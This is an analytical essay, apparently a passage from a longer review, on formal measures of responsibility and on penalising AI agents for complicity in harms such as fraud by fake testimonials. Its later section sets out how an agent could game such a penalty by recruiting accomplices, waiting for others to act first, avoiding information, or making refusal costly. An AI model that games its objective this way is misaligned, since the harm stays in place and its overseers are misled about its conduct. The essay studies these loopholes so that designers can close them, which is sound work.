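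Now suppose that each factory has 20 kg of pollutant and that 15 kg kills the fish. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so neither is responsible when the fish die, which leaves a responsibility gap. The gap arises for the same reason that the but-for test fails in overdetermined cases, but it also covers cases where only one factory pollutes. That factory is not responsible because the other could have polluted, so holding back would not have guaranteed that the fish survived.

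Making the agents decide in turn narrows the gap. If factory A holds back and B, knowing this, pollutes anyway, B is responsible for the fish dying. If A pollutes, neither is responsible for the deaths, because B can't save the fish and A could not have guaranteed their survival when B might have polluted. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call A second-order responsible in this case, because by holding back it could have ensured that somebody would be responsible if the fish died. They compare A to a conference chair who assigns nobody to review a paper. No reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer.

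If three such factories decide in turn, there can be a gap even in second-order responsibility, but the first factory is then third-order responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in a fixed order, and some combination of their actions would have avoided the harm, at least one agent is always responsible at order n or lower.

The theorem guarantees that at least one party is responsible, but not that everyone who contributed is. Suppose factory A does not pollute, and then factories B and C both do. Only B is responsible, at second order. C is not responsible at any order, although it also polluted. Jiang and Naumov regard this as an advantage over blaming B and C as a group, because it identifies one accountable party. If penalties followed this measure, however, C would receive none. The Shapley value would assign half the blame to B and half to C.

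Removing responsibility gaps altogether requires concentrating power. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) considers procedures for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far. It proves that such a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, some agent at some point can guarantee either result. In one example, a dean may decide a question alone or pass it to a committee of three that votes in secret. No committee member can guarantee either result, so the dean is responsible for the result even after delegating the decision.

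This theorem restricts a designer less than it appears to, because it concerns gaps for both possible results, while a penalty for harm concerns only one. Naumov and Tao describe a missile launch that requires an order from the president and two officers turning their keys at the same moment. Each of the three could have prevented a launch, so all are responsible if a launch occurs. The gap appears only if there is no launch when there should have been one.

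The testimonials case has no gap either, because the seller can always stop the fraud by not submitting them and is therefore responsible whenever it succeeds. But if all five agents write testimonials, none of them could have stopped the fraud alone, so the test holds none of them responsible. This research aims to ensure that there is somebody to blame, and a test can meet that aim without blaming any accomplice.

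### Whether the shares have to add up

Under the efficiency axiom, a group's blame is a fixed total to be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that collective responsibility cannot always be divided this way. He compared it to the flavour of a delicious stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a definite amount of it. Cooper would presumably reject the axiom in such cases.

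The stew example is a stronger argument against trying to find the one true division of blame than against choosing a useful one. The Shapley value assigns shares even when the members' acts have an effect only in combination, as with the seller and three writers. It does so by treating interchangeable contributors alike, which is a convention about fairness and does not measure how much of the fraud each of them produced.

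Tort law offers an alternative called joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full damages from any one wrongdoer. Whoever pays may then try to recover part of the money from the others, and Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that blameworthiness matters at that stage. Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez used the Shapley value to divide damages in cases where each wrongdoer's harm depended on what earlier wrongdoers had done, and found that the results fitted some past court decisions well.

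A court has to divide the damages eventually because the victim should be compensated only once. A penalty in an agent's objective compensates nobody, so the penalties of several agents need not add up to the harm. The designer can penalize every contributor for the whole fraud. With λ = 5 and a fee of 1, writing is then worth −4 to each agent, however many writers are recruited.

Penalizing every member for the full harm has two drawbacks. First, it depends on a rule for actual causation to determine who contributed, and anyone who barely qualifies is penalized as much as the seller. Second, it can deter joint work that does more good than harm. Suppose a project causes a harm of 1 and needs four agents, who would each gain 0.3. Their total gain of 1.2 exceeds the harm. With λ = 1, each would take part if penalized a Shapley share of 0.25, but not if penalized the full 1. Deterring such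 projects is a drawback when the harm is a side effect of useful work, but not when the project is a fraud.

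## Subtracting responsibility from an agent's reward

Each agent's penalty has to be combined with a reward in an objective, whether or not the penalties of several agents add up to the harm. Several research groups have written such objectives or used a measure of responsibility to choose actions. Their examples involve doctors, cars and cleaning robots, so a designer who applies the formulas to complicity has to settle some questions that do not come up in those examples.

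### Penalising counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start with an example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment 80% of patients recover, so an objective that depends only on outcomes rates them equally. Doctors favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

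Their measure of harm compares what happens to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. If U(a) is the person's utility after action a, and U(d) their utility in the same circumstances after default action d, the expected harm is

h(a) = E[max(0, U(d) − U(a))]

In the example, the default is to give no treatment, and utility is 1 for recovery and 0 for death. Treatment 2 harms patients who are allergic to it but would have recovered untreated. Half of all patients would recover untreated and, independently, a fifth are allergic, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected harm for treatment 1 is 0.

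The harm-penalised utility subtracts this harm with a weight:

V(a) = U(a) − λ · h(a)

| Treatment | Recovery rate | Patients it saves | Patients it kills | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

Any positive λ makes treatment 1 the better choice. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent gives it as long as λ is below 3. In general, the agent requires 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm, so at λ = 3 it requires four patients saved for each one killed.

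Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness would miss the harm in treatment 2 because it subtracts one overall probability from another, and treatment 2 lowers the probability of death from 0.5 to 0.2. Richens and colleagues compare the outcomes case by case before averaging, so lives saved in some cases do not cancel deaths caused in others.

Penalising bad outcomes more heavily is not a reliable substitute for subtracting responsibility. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment. Two environments can have the same outcome statistics for every action and still differ in which people each action hurts. The objective ranks the actions identically in both environments, so its ranking is wrong in at least one. The theorem shows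 only that such an environment exists, and an agent may never encounter it. Even so, a designer cannot safely replace a causal model with a reward learned from feedback on outcomes.

To adapt the formula to complicity, the designer has to compute h from the customers' utility instead of U, the user's utility. If the user is a dishonest seller, a successful fraud raises U, so an h computed from U would leave out the customers' losses. The designer also has to replace U with the agent's reward R in the first term. If U included the customers' losses, the agent would count harm that it caused 1 + λ times and harm from any other source once. It would then keep some of the agent-neutral reason to break into the seller's account.

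### When someone else would have done the harm anyway

Suppose that Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and that Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Bob loses the clubs either way, so h is 0 for Alice's theft. Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm along selected causal paths. They hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so that she does not rob Bob, and ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed him either. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice did him a direct harm of 1, although the total harm is 0.

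The same method detects the harm done by a writer whom the seller could have replaced. Suppose two other agents have written fake testimonials, and the seller would hire a substitute if agent 1 did not write one. The total harm from agent 1's testimonial is then 0, but the direct harm is 1 when the substitute is held at "not hired".

A causal model cannot determine whether to use the direct harm or the total harm. In one case from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same equations. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired in order to change what Eve would do. Both verdicts seem right, but the second depends on Alice's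 reason for acting, which the equations do not contain.

Complicity makes it harder to choose which paths to count, because accomplices such as agent 6, who gives writer 1 a false purchase record, do harm only through other people's choices. The designer has to keep the paths by which an agent's help enables someone else to do wrong, and ignore only those by which its refusal would prompt someone else to step in.

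Subtracting total harm or direct harm does not penalize an agent whose help is surplus. When all five agents write at the same time, agent 1's decision has no effect on the others, so there is no path through their decisions to ignore. The other four testimonials are enough without agent 1's, so its total harm and direct harm are both 0. If agent 1 is instead unsure what the others will do, its expected harm equals its degree of blameworthiness ignoring costs, which is close to 0 when the others are likely to write.

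A rival definition by Beckers, Hana Chockler and Halpern requires the act to be an actual cause of the bad outcome. It counts Alice's theft as harmful without a choice of paths, but it does not count the act of a single surplus writer, who is only part of a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. Richens and colleagues object that it also counts some harmless acts as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning. One sniper will shoot him if an officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If one holds fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as a cause of a death he could not have prevented.

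### Two cars in the snow

Mu and Najib subtract a share of responsibility instead of a quantity of harm:

objective = expected payoff − λ · (agent's Shapley share of responsibility)

Each agent's share is its Shapley value for a set of scores, one for each group of agents. A group's score is the probability of harm when its members do what they actually do and everyone outside the group acts to make the harm as unlikely as possible.

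Their example has two cars approaching a junction in snow. The cars crash unless at least one of them stops. If car 1 brakes, it stops with probability 0.8, while car 2's brakes work with probability only 0.4. Suppose that neither car brakes. The group scores are:

- *Neither car in the group.* Both brake, and they crash only if both fail to stop: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- *Car 1 only.* Car 1 does not brake, car 2 does, and they crash if car 2 fails to stop: 0.6.
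- *Car 2 only.* Car 2 does not brake, car 1 does, and they crash if car 1 fails to stop: 0.2.
- *Both cars.* Neither brakes, and they crash for certain: 1.

| Order of joining | Car 1 adds | Car 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, then car 2 | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Car 2, then car 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Car 1 gets the larger share because its brakes are better and it could have done more to prevent the crash. The shares sum to 0.88. Nobody is responsible for the other 0.12, the risk that would remain even if both cars braked.

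Now suppose each car chooses whether to brake. Mu and Najib give car 1 a payoff of 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, and car 2 a payoff of 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. A crash adds −3 to car 1's payoff and −1 to car 2's. Braking gives car 1 a higher payoff, a lower risk of crashing and no responsibility, so it brakes whatever car 2 does and whatever the value of λ.

With car 1 braking, a group without car 2 has a score of 0.12 and a group with a car 2 that does not brake has a score of 0.2. Car 2 therefore adds 0.08 in either order of joining, and its options are:

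| Car 2's action | P(crash) | Expected payoff | Share | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not brake | 0.20 | 3 − 0.20 = 2.80 | 0.08 | 2.80 − 0.08λ |
| Brakes | 0.12 | 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

Car 2 brakes only if 2.80 − 0.08λ is less than 0.88, so λ must exceed 1.92/0.08 = 24. Above that value, the penalty cuts the probability of a crash from 0.2 to 0.12. At λ = 10, the weight in Mu and Najib's illustration, car 2 does not brake. If a crash replaced the other payoff instead of adding to it, the threshold would be 18.

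When car 1 brakes, car 2's share of 0.08 equals the risk it adds, so penalising the crash would give the same threshold. This holds whenever everyone else is doing their best to prevent the harm. The two penalties differ when others behave badly. If car 1 does not brake, car 2 adds 0.4 to the probability of a crash by not braking either, but its share is only 0.24. Not braking gains car 2 1.6 in expected payoff, so a penalty on the crash makes it brake once λ exceeds 4, while a penalty on its share requires λ to exceed about 6.7. The Shapley share is therefore a weaker deterrent in cases of complicity, where someone else is also contributing to the harm.

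The assumption about outsiders can also make agent 1 partly responsible for the fraud even if it merely refuses, because minimising the fraud would include breaking into the seller's account.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also limit its responsibility without knowing any probabilities. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, imagine a robot that waters plants, empties bins and does other jobs in a shopping centre, where a customer may get in its way. The robot is passively responsible for a failure if it could have prevented it, given what the customer actually did. Before acting, the robot considers everything the customer might do and finds the worst set of results it could be responsible for under each plan.

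Parker and colleagues prove that the plans that minimise this anticipated responsibility are exactly those that minimise worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the result and the best result the agent could have achieved, given what the others did. Their paper uses "expected" responsibility to mean the worst case, since the model has no probabilities to average over.

An agent also has an excuse for not choosing an alternative if its own plan would have done better than that alternative had the other agents behaved in some other way. The plans that minimise inexcusable responsibility are exactly the undominated ones, meaning that no other plan does at least as well in every case and better in some. There is always at least one plan that minimises both regret and inexcusable responsibility.

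The difference between the two standards matters for a paid accomplice. Suppose agent 1 values preventing the fraud above earning the fee, and can only write or refuse. Its worst regret from writing is over a fraud it could have prevented by refusing, which happens if exactly two others write. Its worst regret from refusing is over a lost fee. An agent that minimises regret therefore refuses, even if it is almost certain that all four others will write. But agent 1 has an excuse for writing, because if all four others wrote, it would earn the fee and the fraud would happen anyway. An agent that avoided only inexcusable responsibility could therefore write and earn the fee.

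Minimising regret prevents extra helpers from diluting the score, but it also gives full weight to remote coincidences. Parker and colleagues themselves doubt that the plan with the least worst-case regret is always best, because another plan may do much better overall. The rule is also agent-neutral in effect, since passive responsibility covers whatever the agent could have prevented. If agent 1 can reliably stop the fraud by breaking into the seller's account, that plan minimises its regret.

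### Leaving other people room to act

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how far one moving agent restricts another. They take all the accelerations available to agent j and find the portion, Vⱼ, that would avoid a collision. Agent i's responsibility towards j is then the proportion of Vⱼ that i's movement removes, compared with the movement that people would normally expect of i:

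[Vⱼ if i moves as expected − Vⱼ given i's actual movement] / Vⱼ if i moves as expected

When a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves the pedestrian 30% fewer safe options, the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, giving the robot 10% more options, and so scores −0.1. The score does not depend on what the affected person then does, so near misses count as well as collisions.

An agent can use the scores to choose its next movement. In a crowd of eight simulated by George and colleagues, one agent predicted the others' movements and searched through its own possible accelerations. Most of these gave some neighbours more room and others less, so the agent needed a way to combine the scores. Its choices were very different depending on whether it minimised the average, highest or lowest score. The designer of a complicity penalty must also decide how to combine scores when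 an act affects several people. Penalising the average lets the agent offset restricting one person by giving way to others, while penalising the highest score protects whoever is worst affected.

This measure has two faults as a penalty for complicity. When two agents close in on a third from opposite sides and leave it no safe movement, each scores 0, because either alone would have had the same effect. George and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measures of group responsibility for such cases. The more basic fault is that accomplices usually give the principal wrongdoer more options, so a neighbour who lends a burglar a ladder would score as courteous towards the burglar. The penalty should count only the effect on the householder's options, which means the designer has to decide in advance who the potential victims are.

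### Whose model and which baseline

Calculating counterfactual harm requires a causal model detailed enough to show what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Experiments do not usually provide such a model, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm when the model is unknown. For example, the probability that a treatment kills someone who would otherwise have recovered cannot exceed either the recovery rate without treatment or the death rate with it.

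For both treatments in their example, these rates are 0.5 and 0.2, so the bound is 0.2. The bound never understates the harm, but it is crude. The true harms are 0 and 0.1, yet the bound is the same for both treatments because their outcome statistics are the same. An agent that used the bound would leave patients untreated once λ exceeded 1.5, even though treatment 1 harms nobody.

Knowing part of the mechanism can remove the problem. An extra testimonial never makes a fraud fail, so the expected harm from writing one is the rise in the probability that the fraud succeeds. A designer can estimate that rise from how often frauds succeed with and without the testimonial, provided the two sets of cases are otherwise similar.

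The penalty also needs a source of probabilities. If they come from a separate model that the agent cannot alter, the agent cannot benefit from its own errors, but the penalty leaves out some of what the agent knows about the case.

The baseline depends partly on duties, which no formula supplies. Richens and colleagues point out that Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her own golf clubs, so the natural default is that she keeps them. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for a set, the natural default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him. If the baseline for a doctor is giving no treatment, then withholding treatment does no harm. If the baseline is giving treatment 1, withholding it has an expected harm of 0.3, since 30% of patients would die untreated but recover with the treatment.

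Refusal is a good baseline for a freelance writing agent. An agent that the marketplace employs to screen testimonials needs a different baseline, because ignoring a fake would be a failure to do its job. An agent that follows its baseline always scores 0, so the designer should be wary of basing it on what other agents normally do. If most agents in a marketplace sell fake testimonials, that baseline would let an agent write one without penalty.

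George and colleagues show that changing the norm can reverse the sign of a score. In one example, an agent meets two others coming the other way and slows down without turning. This gives the others extra room if the norm is to hold one's course, but takes room away from one of them if the norm is to move to the left.

### Setting the penalty weight

An agent gives up a harmful act when λ exceeds what it gains from the act divided by its responsibility for the harm. A penalty is easy to set if this threshold stays roughly constant across cases that deserve similar treatment. The thresholds for a testimonial that pays 1 are:

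| Measure | Each other agent writes with probability 0.5 | Each other agent writes with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected counterfactual harm | 2.7 | 20.6 |
| Degree of blame | 1.9 | 2.4 |

A designer who uses counterfactual harm and wants to deter agent 1 in both cases needs a λ of about 21. At that weight, the agent would also turn down an honest editing job for the same fee if the job had a 5% chance of enabling a fraud of the same size. With the degree of blame, a λ of 2.5 is enough to deter agent 1 in both cases, and the agent would accept the editing job unless its expected responsibility exceeded 0.4. The designer therefore has to choose the measure before choosing λ.

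How sensitive behaviour is to λ also varies with the task. When Richens and colleagues applied their objective to data on the antipsychotic aripiprazole, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no penalty and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the top of the range, a small reduction in dose could avoid 90% of the expected harm while losing only 2% of the benefit.

In another of their examples, the assistant's behavior changes abruptly as λ increases. The assistant manages an investment for Alice with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. When λ is below about 12, it multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. Above that value, it makes the safe trade. It never chooses a moderate multiple, whatever the value of λ. If a designer sets λ slightly too low for such a task,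 the penalty provides almost no protection.

### One contribution now or two later

Richens and colleagues extend their objective to agents that carry out long series of tasks. They subtract λ · h from the reward at each step and add up the results, discounting later steps. This leaves a loophole, because the agent may help with one fraud now to avoid helping with more later.

Suppose that a seller offers agent 1 a fee of 1 for a fake testimonial that will be pivotal, so that its responsibility is 1. Next week the agent will also have 20 editing jobs, each paying 1. If it writes the testimonial today, all 20 will be honest. If it refuses, the seller will hide two equally pivotal requests among them, and the agent will not be able to tell which they are. Each job would then carry an expected responsibility of 0.1. With λ = 5 and no discounting, the agent's plans compare as follows:

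| Plan | Fees | Total responsibility | Objective with a summed penalty | Limit of 0.2 on each act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write today and take next week's jobs | 21 | 1 | 21 − 5 = 16 | Forbids today's testimonial |
| Refuse today and take next week's jobs | 20 | 2 | 20 − 10 = 10 | Permits every act |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | Permits every act |

The summed penalty leads the agent to write the testimonial. Discounting changes this only if the agent values next week at no more than 0.4 times this week. A limit on each act rules out today's testimonial, whatever the agent expects to happen later. The agent then refuses, takes the 20 jobs, and unknowingly helps with two frauds instead of one.

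That is a real drawback, but the summed penalty has a worse one, because it lets the seller recruit the agent by threatening to involve it in more wrongdoing later, just as kidnappers can control an agent that minimises total harm. With the limit, the threat has no effect on what the agent does today.

A softer alternative is a penalty that counts only the current act. Writing today then yields 21 − 5 = 16 and refusing yields 20, so the agent refuses. It would still write for a fee above 5, which the limit would not allow. The measure must also count how today's act leads to the agent's own later contributions. Otherwise the agent could sign a contract today that commits it to writing next week, without a penalty for signing.

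A limit on each act does not restrict the total. An agent could take a hundred jobs, each with an expected responsibility of 0.19, and expect to contribute to 19 frauds. The designer can address this by combining the limit with a summed penalty on the acts the limit permits. The agent may then trade one small risk against another, but it may not exceed the limit, even to avoid later contributions.

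## How an agent could lower its score and leave the harm in place

An agent that subtracts a responsibility score from its reward can improve its objective by contributing less to harm. It can also keep contributing and lower the score by changing its inputs: how many others contribute, what the agent believes, what it would lose by refusing, who stands between its act and the harm, or which causal model and baseline apply. An optimiser can do this without a dishonest motive if it finds that it gives up less reward by changing an input than by turning down the work.

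Most of the evidence on how tempting these options are comes from experiments on people, who respond to guilt, reputation and the threat of punishment. None of the experiments discussed here trained an agent against a responsibility score, so they show which excuses people use but not how often a trained agent would find the same ones.

### Adding contributors

If agent 1 is one of three writers and recruits two more, its degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/3, but the customers lose just as much. With λ = 5 and a fee of 2, writing is worth 2 − 5 = −3 to the agent when there are three writers and 2 − 5/3 ≈ 0.33 when there are five. An agent that would have refused to write will therefore recruit two others and write if recruiting them costs it less than 0.33.

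The objection to such scores is old. An essay from Indiana University discusses Shirley Jackson's story of a village of about 300 people who stone one of their neighbours to death. If blame is proportional to contribution, each villager bears about 1/300 of it, and a murderer could reduce his share to almost nothing by having a million helpers each drop a grain of sand on the victim. If surplus help carries no blame, criminals can clear everyone by recruiting one more accomplice than the crime needs. Chockler and Halpern's score avoids that extreme result, but an agent can still lower its score by recruiting accomplices.

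According to the essay, everyone who knowingly takes part is fully responsible. Someone who counts on an accomplice's help can treat it as part of the background, like the mechanism of a gun, and is then in the same position as a lone killer. This argument is persuasive when people plan a killing together, but less so when a writer sells one testimonial to a stranger. It also implies that the person who drops a single grain of sand is as guilty as the person who organised the murder.

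A less drastic repair is to score everything the agent did as one policy. The designer compares "recruit two writers and write" with "recruit nobody and refuse". Under the alternative policy only two testimonials exist and the fraud fails, so the agent is pivotal again:

| Measure | Three writers | Five writers, recruiting ignored | Five writers, recruiting included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
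| Degree of blameworthiness, ignoring costs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Beckers's degree, with α = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley share | 1/4 | 1/10 | 2/5 |

Agent 1's Shapley share ends up higher than it started, because the recruits can't help the fraud without agent 1, which makes agent 1 as indispensable as the seller. Adding up the degrees of responsibility for agent 1's separate acts also works here, since the testimonial and the two recruitments score 1/3 each, for a total of 1.

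This fix requires the designer to trace which other contributors the agent brought in. An agent might post a public advertisement for writers and attract two who later work for the seller. It would then receive the same penalty as an agent that recruited them for the fraud, unless the score also depends on what it expected when it posted the advertisement.

### Waiting for others to go first

Scoring the whole policy does not stop an agent from lowering its score by waiting for others to act first. If four others have volunteered without prompting, agent 1 can write the fifth testimonial at a score of 1/3, and no policy available to it would have resulted in fewer than four testimonials.

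Agents that all have the penalty can complete a fraud together in this way. Suppose five of them decide in turn, the fee is 2, and each foresees what the later ones will do. The fifth agent writes if the other four have written, because its score is then 1/3. If three testimonials are already in, the fourth agent expects the fifth to follow and writes for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, so all five write. If the marketplace had room for only three testimonials, nobody would write the last one and the fraud would fail.

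People behave similarly. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered participants €10 to agree to the gassing of a healthy mouse. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have been killed anyway, which participants learned afterwards.) Of the 124 participants who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which would die if even one member took the money. Of these participants, 58.6% took it, and all the groups' mice died.

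Participants who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues model the choice with a moral cost c, measured in multiples of the value of €10, and the probability p that the participant assigns to all the other members refusing. The participant takes the money if c × p is at most 1. This is the penalised objective when the fee is 1, the penalty weight is c, and the score is the degree of blameworthiness with costs ignored.

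The fitted model implies that only about 9% of people would agree to kill eight mice if deciding alone. It also implies that once everyone had learned how likely the others were to refuse, almost nobody would refuse except the 14% or so whose choice does not depend on being pivotal. These extrapolations assume that how strongly people object to the killing is unrelated to their beliefs about others. But a penalty based on blameworthiness also depends on the chance of being pivotal, and an AI agent may learn how likely others are to refuse faster than people do.

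A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer. Of the participants deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation, 58.3% kept the money, and the figure rose by 12.5 percentage points when the groups played again. Repetition made almost no difference among people deciding alone.

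When group members chose one after another and could see earlier choices, 72.1% kept the money. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, about 95% of those who chose later also kept the money. In the first round, the first person in each group was no more selfish than people deciding alone (43.3% kept the money), but in the second round the first person was much more selfish (76.7%). By then, most of those who had given up the money in the first round had seen a later member cancel the donation anyway.

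To deter an agent that waits, the designer needs a score that stops falling at some point as contributors join, or a minimum charge.

### Not finding out

Several measures depend on the agent's own probabilities, so the agent can try to lower its score by controlling what it learns. Whether this works depends on how the measure averages over what the agent does not know.

A well-known experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, shows the difference. One player chose between two actions that also determined another player's payment. Action A paid the chooser $6 and action B paid $5. In the open version, A gave the other player $1 and B gave the other player $5, and 74% chose B. In the hidden version, the other player's payments might have been swapped, depending on a coin flip, and the chooser could find out by clicking a button. About half did not click. When the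 payments had not been swapped, so that the two players' interests conflicted, only 37% chose B.

Treat the other player's receiving only $1 as the harm. A chooser who has not looked gives that harm a probability of 1/2 under either action, so choosing A does not raise it and the degree of blameworthiness is 0. A chooser who looks and finds a conflict has a blameworthiness of 1 for choosing A. Now suppose that the chooser subtracts λ dollars for each unit of the score, with λ above 1:

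| Measure | Don't look, choose A | Look, then choose the harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of blameworthiness, ignoring costs | $6 | $5.50 on average |
| Degree of blame | $6 − λ/2 | $5.50 on average |

An agent penalised for blameworthiness never looks, whereas one penalised for its degree of blame always looks, because choosing A without looking has a degree of blame of 1/2. Harm prevented in one case cancels harm done in the other under blameworthiness, but not under the degree of blame or counterfactual harm.

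People may avoid clicking for reasons unrelated to guilt, such as the effort or the short delay. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ruled these out by having participants open one of two folders, one that showed the other player's payments and one that hid them. Fair choices still fell from 78% to 22%, although only 27 people made choices in the experiment. In both experiments, everyone who stayed ignorant in the conflicting game chose the selfish action.

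Even the degree of blame can reward ignorance if it is used with a threshold. Suppose a job paying 1 has a 15% chance of being a pivotal contribution to a fraud, and the attached brief would show whether it is. If the only constraint is a limit of 0.2 on the degree of blame for each act, an agent that leaves the brief unread may take every such job and earns 1 per job. If it reads the brief, it has to turn down 15% of the jobs and earns 0.85 on average. Adding a penalty on permitted acts, with λ = 5, reverses this, because an unread job is then worth 1 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.25.

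The agent's starting beliefs can be a bigger problem. If the penalty uses the probabilities the agent states, and the agent states no probability of fraud until it sees evidence of fraud, it receives no penalty for leaving a brief unopened. Training would then favour agents that leave briefs unopened, because they earn 1 while careful agents earn 0.85.

An agent can also lower its score by assuming that others will do the harm anyway. This lowers its blameworthiness much more than its degree of blame. Falk and colleagues found little sign that people distort their beliefs in this way. Participants in the charity groups greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal, and their estimates did not differ significantly from those of spectators with no stake in the choice. This finding may not hold for an optimiser.

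The usual fix is to score the agent by the beliefs it should have had, as with the doctor who ignored the warning. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest using society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe. Chockler and Halpern apply this standard to tests as well as reading. If a doctor should have checked a patient's blood pressure, the score uses what the doctor would have believed after checking it. For agent 1, a separate model could read the brief and estimate the probability of fraud.

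This has several costs:

- *Somebody must decide how much enquiry is reasonable.* Reading one brief is cheap, but investigating every client of a busy writing service would cost more than most jobs pay.
- *It encourages prying.* If the score assumes that a reasonable agent reads everything available, the agent has a reason to search files that its users expected it to leave alone.
- *It makes the score harder to predict.* An agent that has not made the enquiry itself can only guess what the separate model will conclude.
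- *It does not help when the convenient belief is true.* If four others really are going to write, a reasonable agent would expect them to.

### Making refusal expensive

An agent is less blameworthy when the alternative is costly, so it can lower its score by raising the cost of refusing. The committee members, for example, could do this by making their votes harder to change.

Suppose that agent 1's testimonial will be pivotal and that N, which determines how much a cost excuses, is 2. Before the seller places the order, agent 1 signs a contract that makes it pay 1.8 if it turns down any work. Its blameworthiness for writing falls from 1 to (2 − 1.8)/2 = 0.1. With a fee of 1 and λ = 5, its options are:

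| Agent 1's policy | Reward | Blameworthiness | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, write | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| No contract, refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign the contract, write | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sign the contract, refuse | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |

Agent 1 signs and writes. It never has to pay the 1.8, so the excuse costs it nothing.

N has to exceed the cost of every available action. Always setting it at twice the highest cost would partly fix the problem, because no cost could then cut the score by more than half. The contract would lower agent 1's blameworthiness only to 0.5, writing would be worth −1.5, and agent 1 would do better by not signing and refusing. But someone who could prevent a harm only by giving up their life would still get half of the full blame.

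Friedenberg and Halpern allow the costs, like the beliefs, to come from society's view instead of the agent's. This stops the agent from exaggerating its costs, but it doesn't help with the contract, because the 1.8 is a real cost by anyone's standards.

The designer can instead score the contract and the testimonial as one policy and compare it with never signing and refusing. That alternative costs nothing, so the score returns to 1. But this rule also ignores commitments that agents make in good faith. If an agent promises a client a month of exclusive work and discovers on the last day that one job is fraudulent, it gets no allowance for the cost of breaking its promise. It would be fairer to ignore only the costs that an agent took on in anticipation of a fraud, but then the score again depends on what the agent knew or should have found out.

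A wrongdoer can also make refusing worse for the agent. If the designer's formula excuses agents that act under threat, a seller who knows this can attach a threat to every order. Capping the discount for threats limits how much the seller gains from this, but it also penalizes agents under serious duress more heavily.

### Working through others

Agent 1could get one sub-agent to write the testimonial and another to submit it. Suppose the fraud needs three testimonials, exactly three arrive, and either sub-agent could decline. The fraud then depends on the seller, agents 1 to 3 and the two sub-agents. That makes six parties instead of four, so agent 1's Shapley share falls from 1/4 to 1/6. Its degree of responsibility stays at 1, because the fraud still fails without its instructions. A measure would fall to 0 if it followed the traditional legal rule that a later free choice breaks the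 causal chain.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can shift blame by delegating. A "dictator" could split 20 points equally among four players, or give 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. He could also leave the decision to the second player, who had the same interest in the unfair split. A receiver could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the others. When the unfair split resulted, receivers deducted the following on average:

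| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

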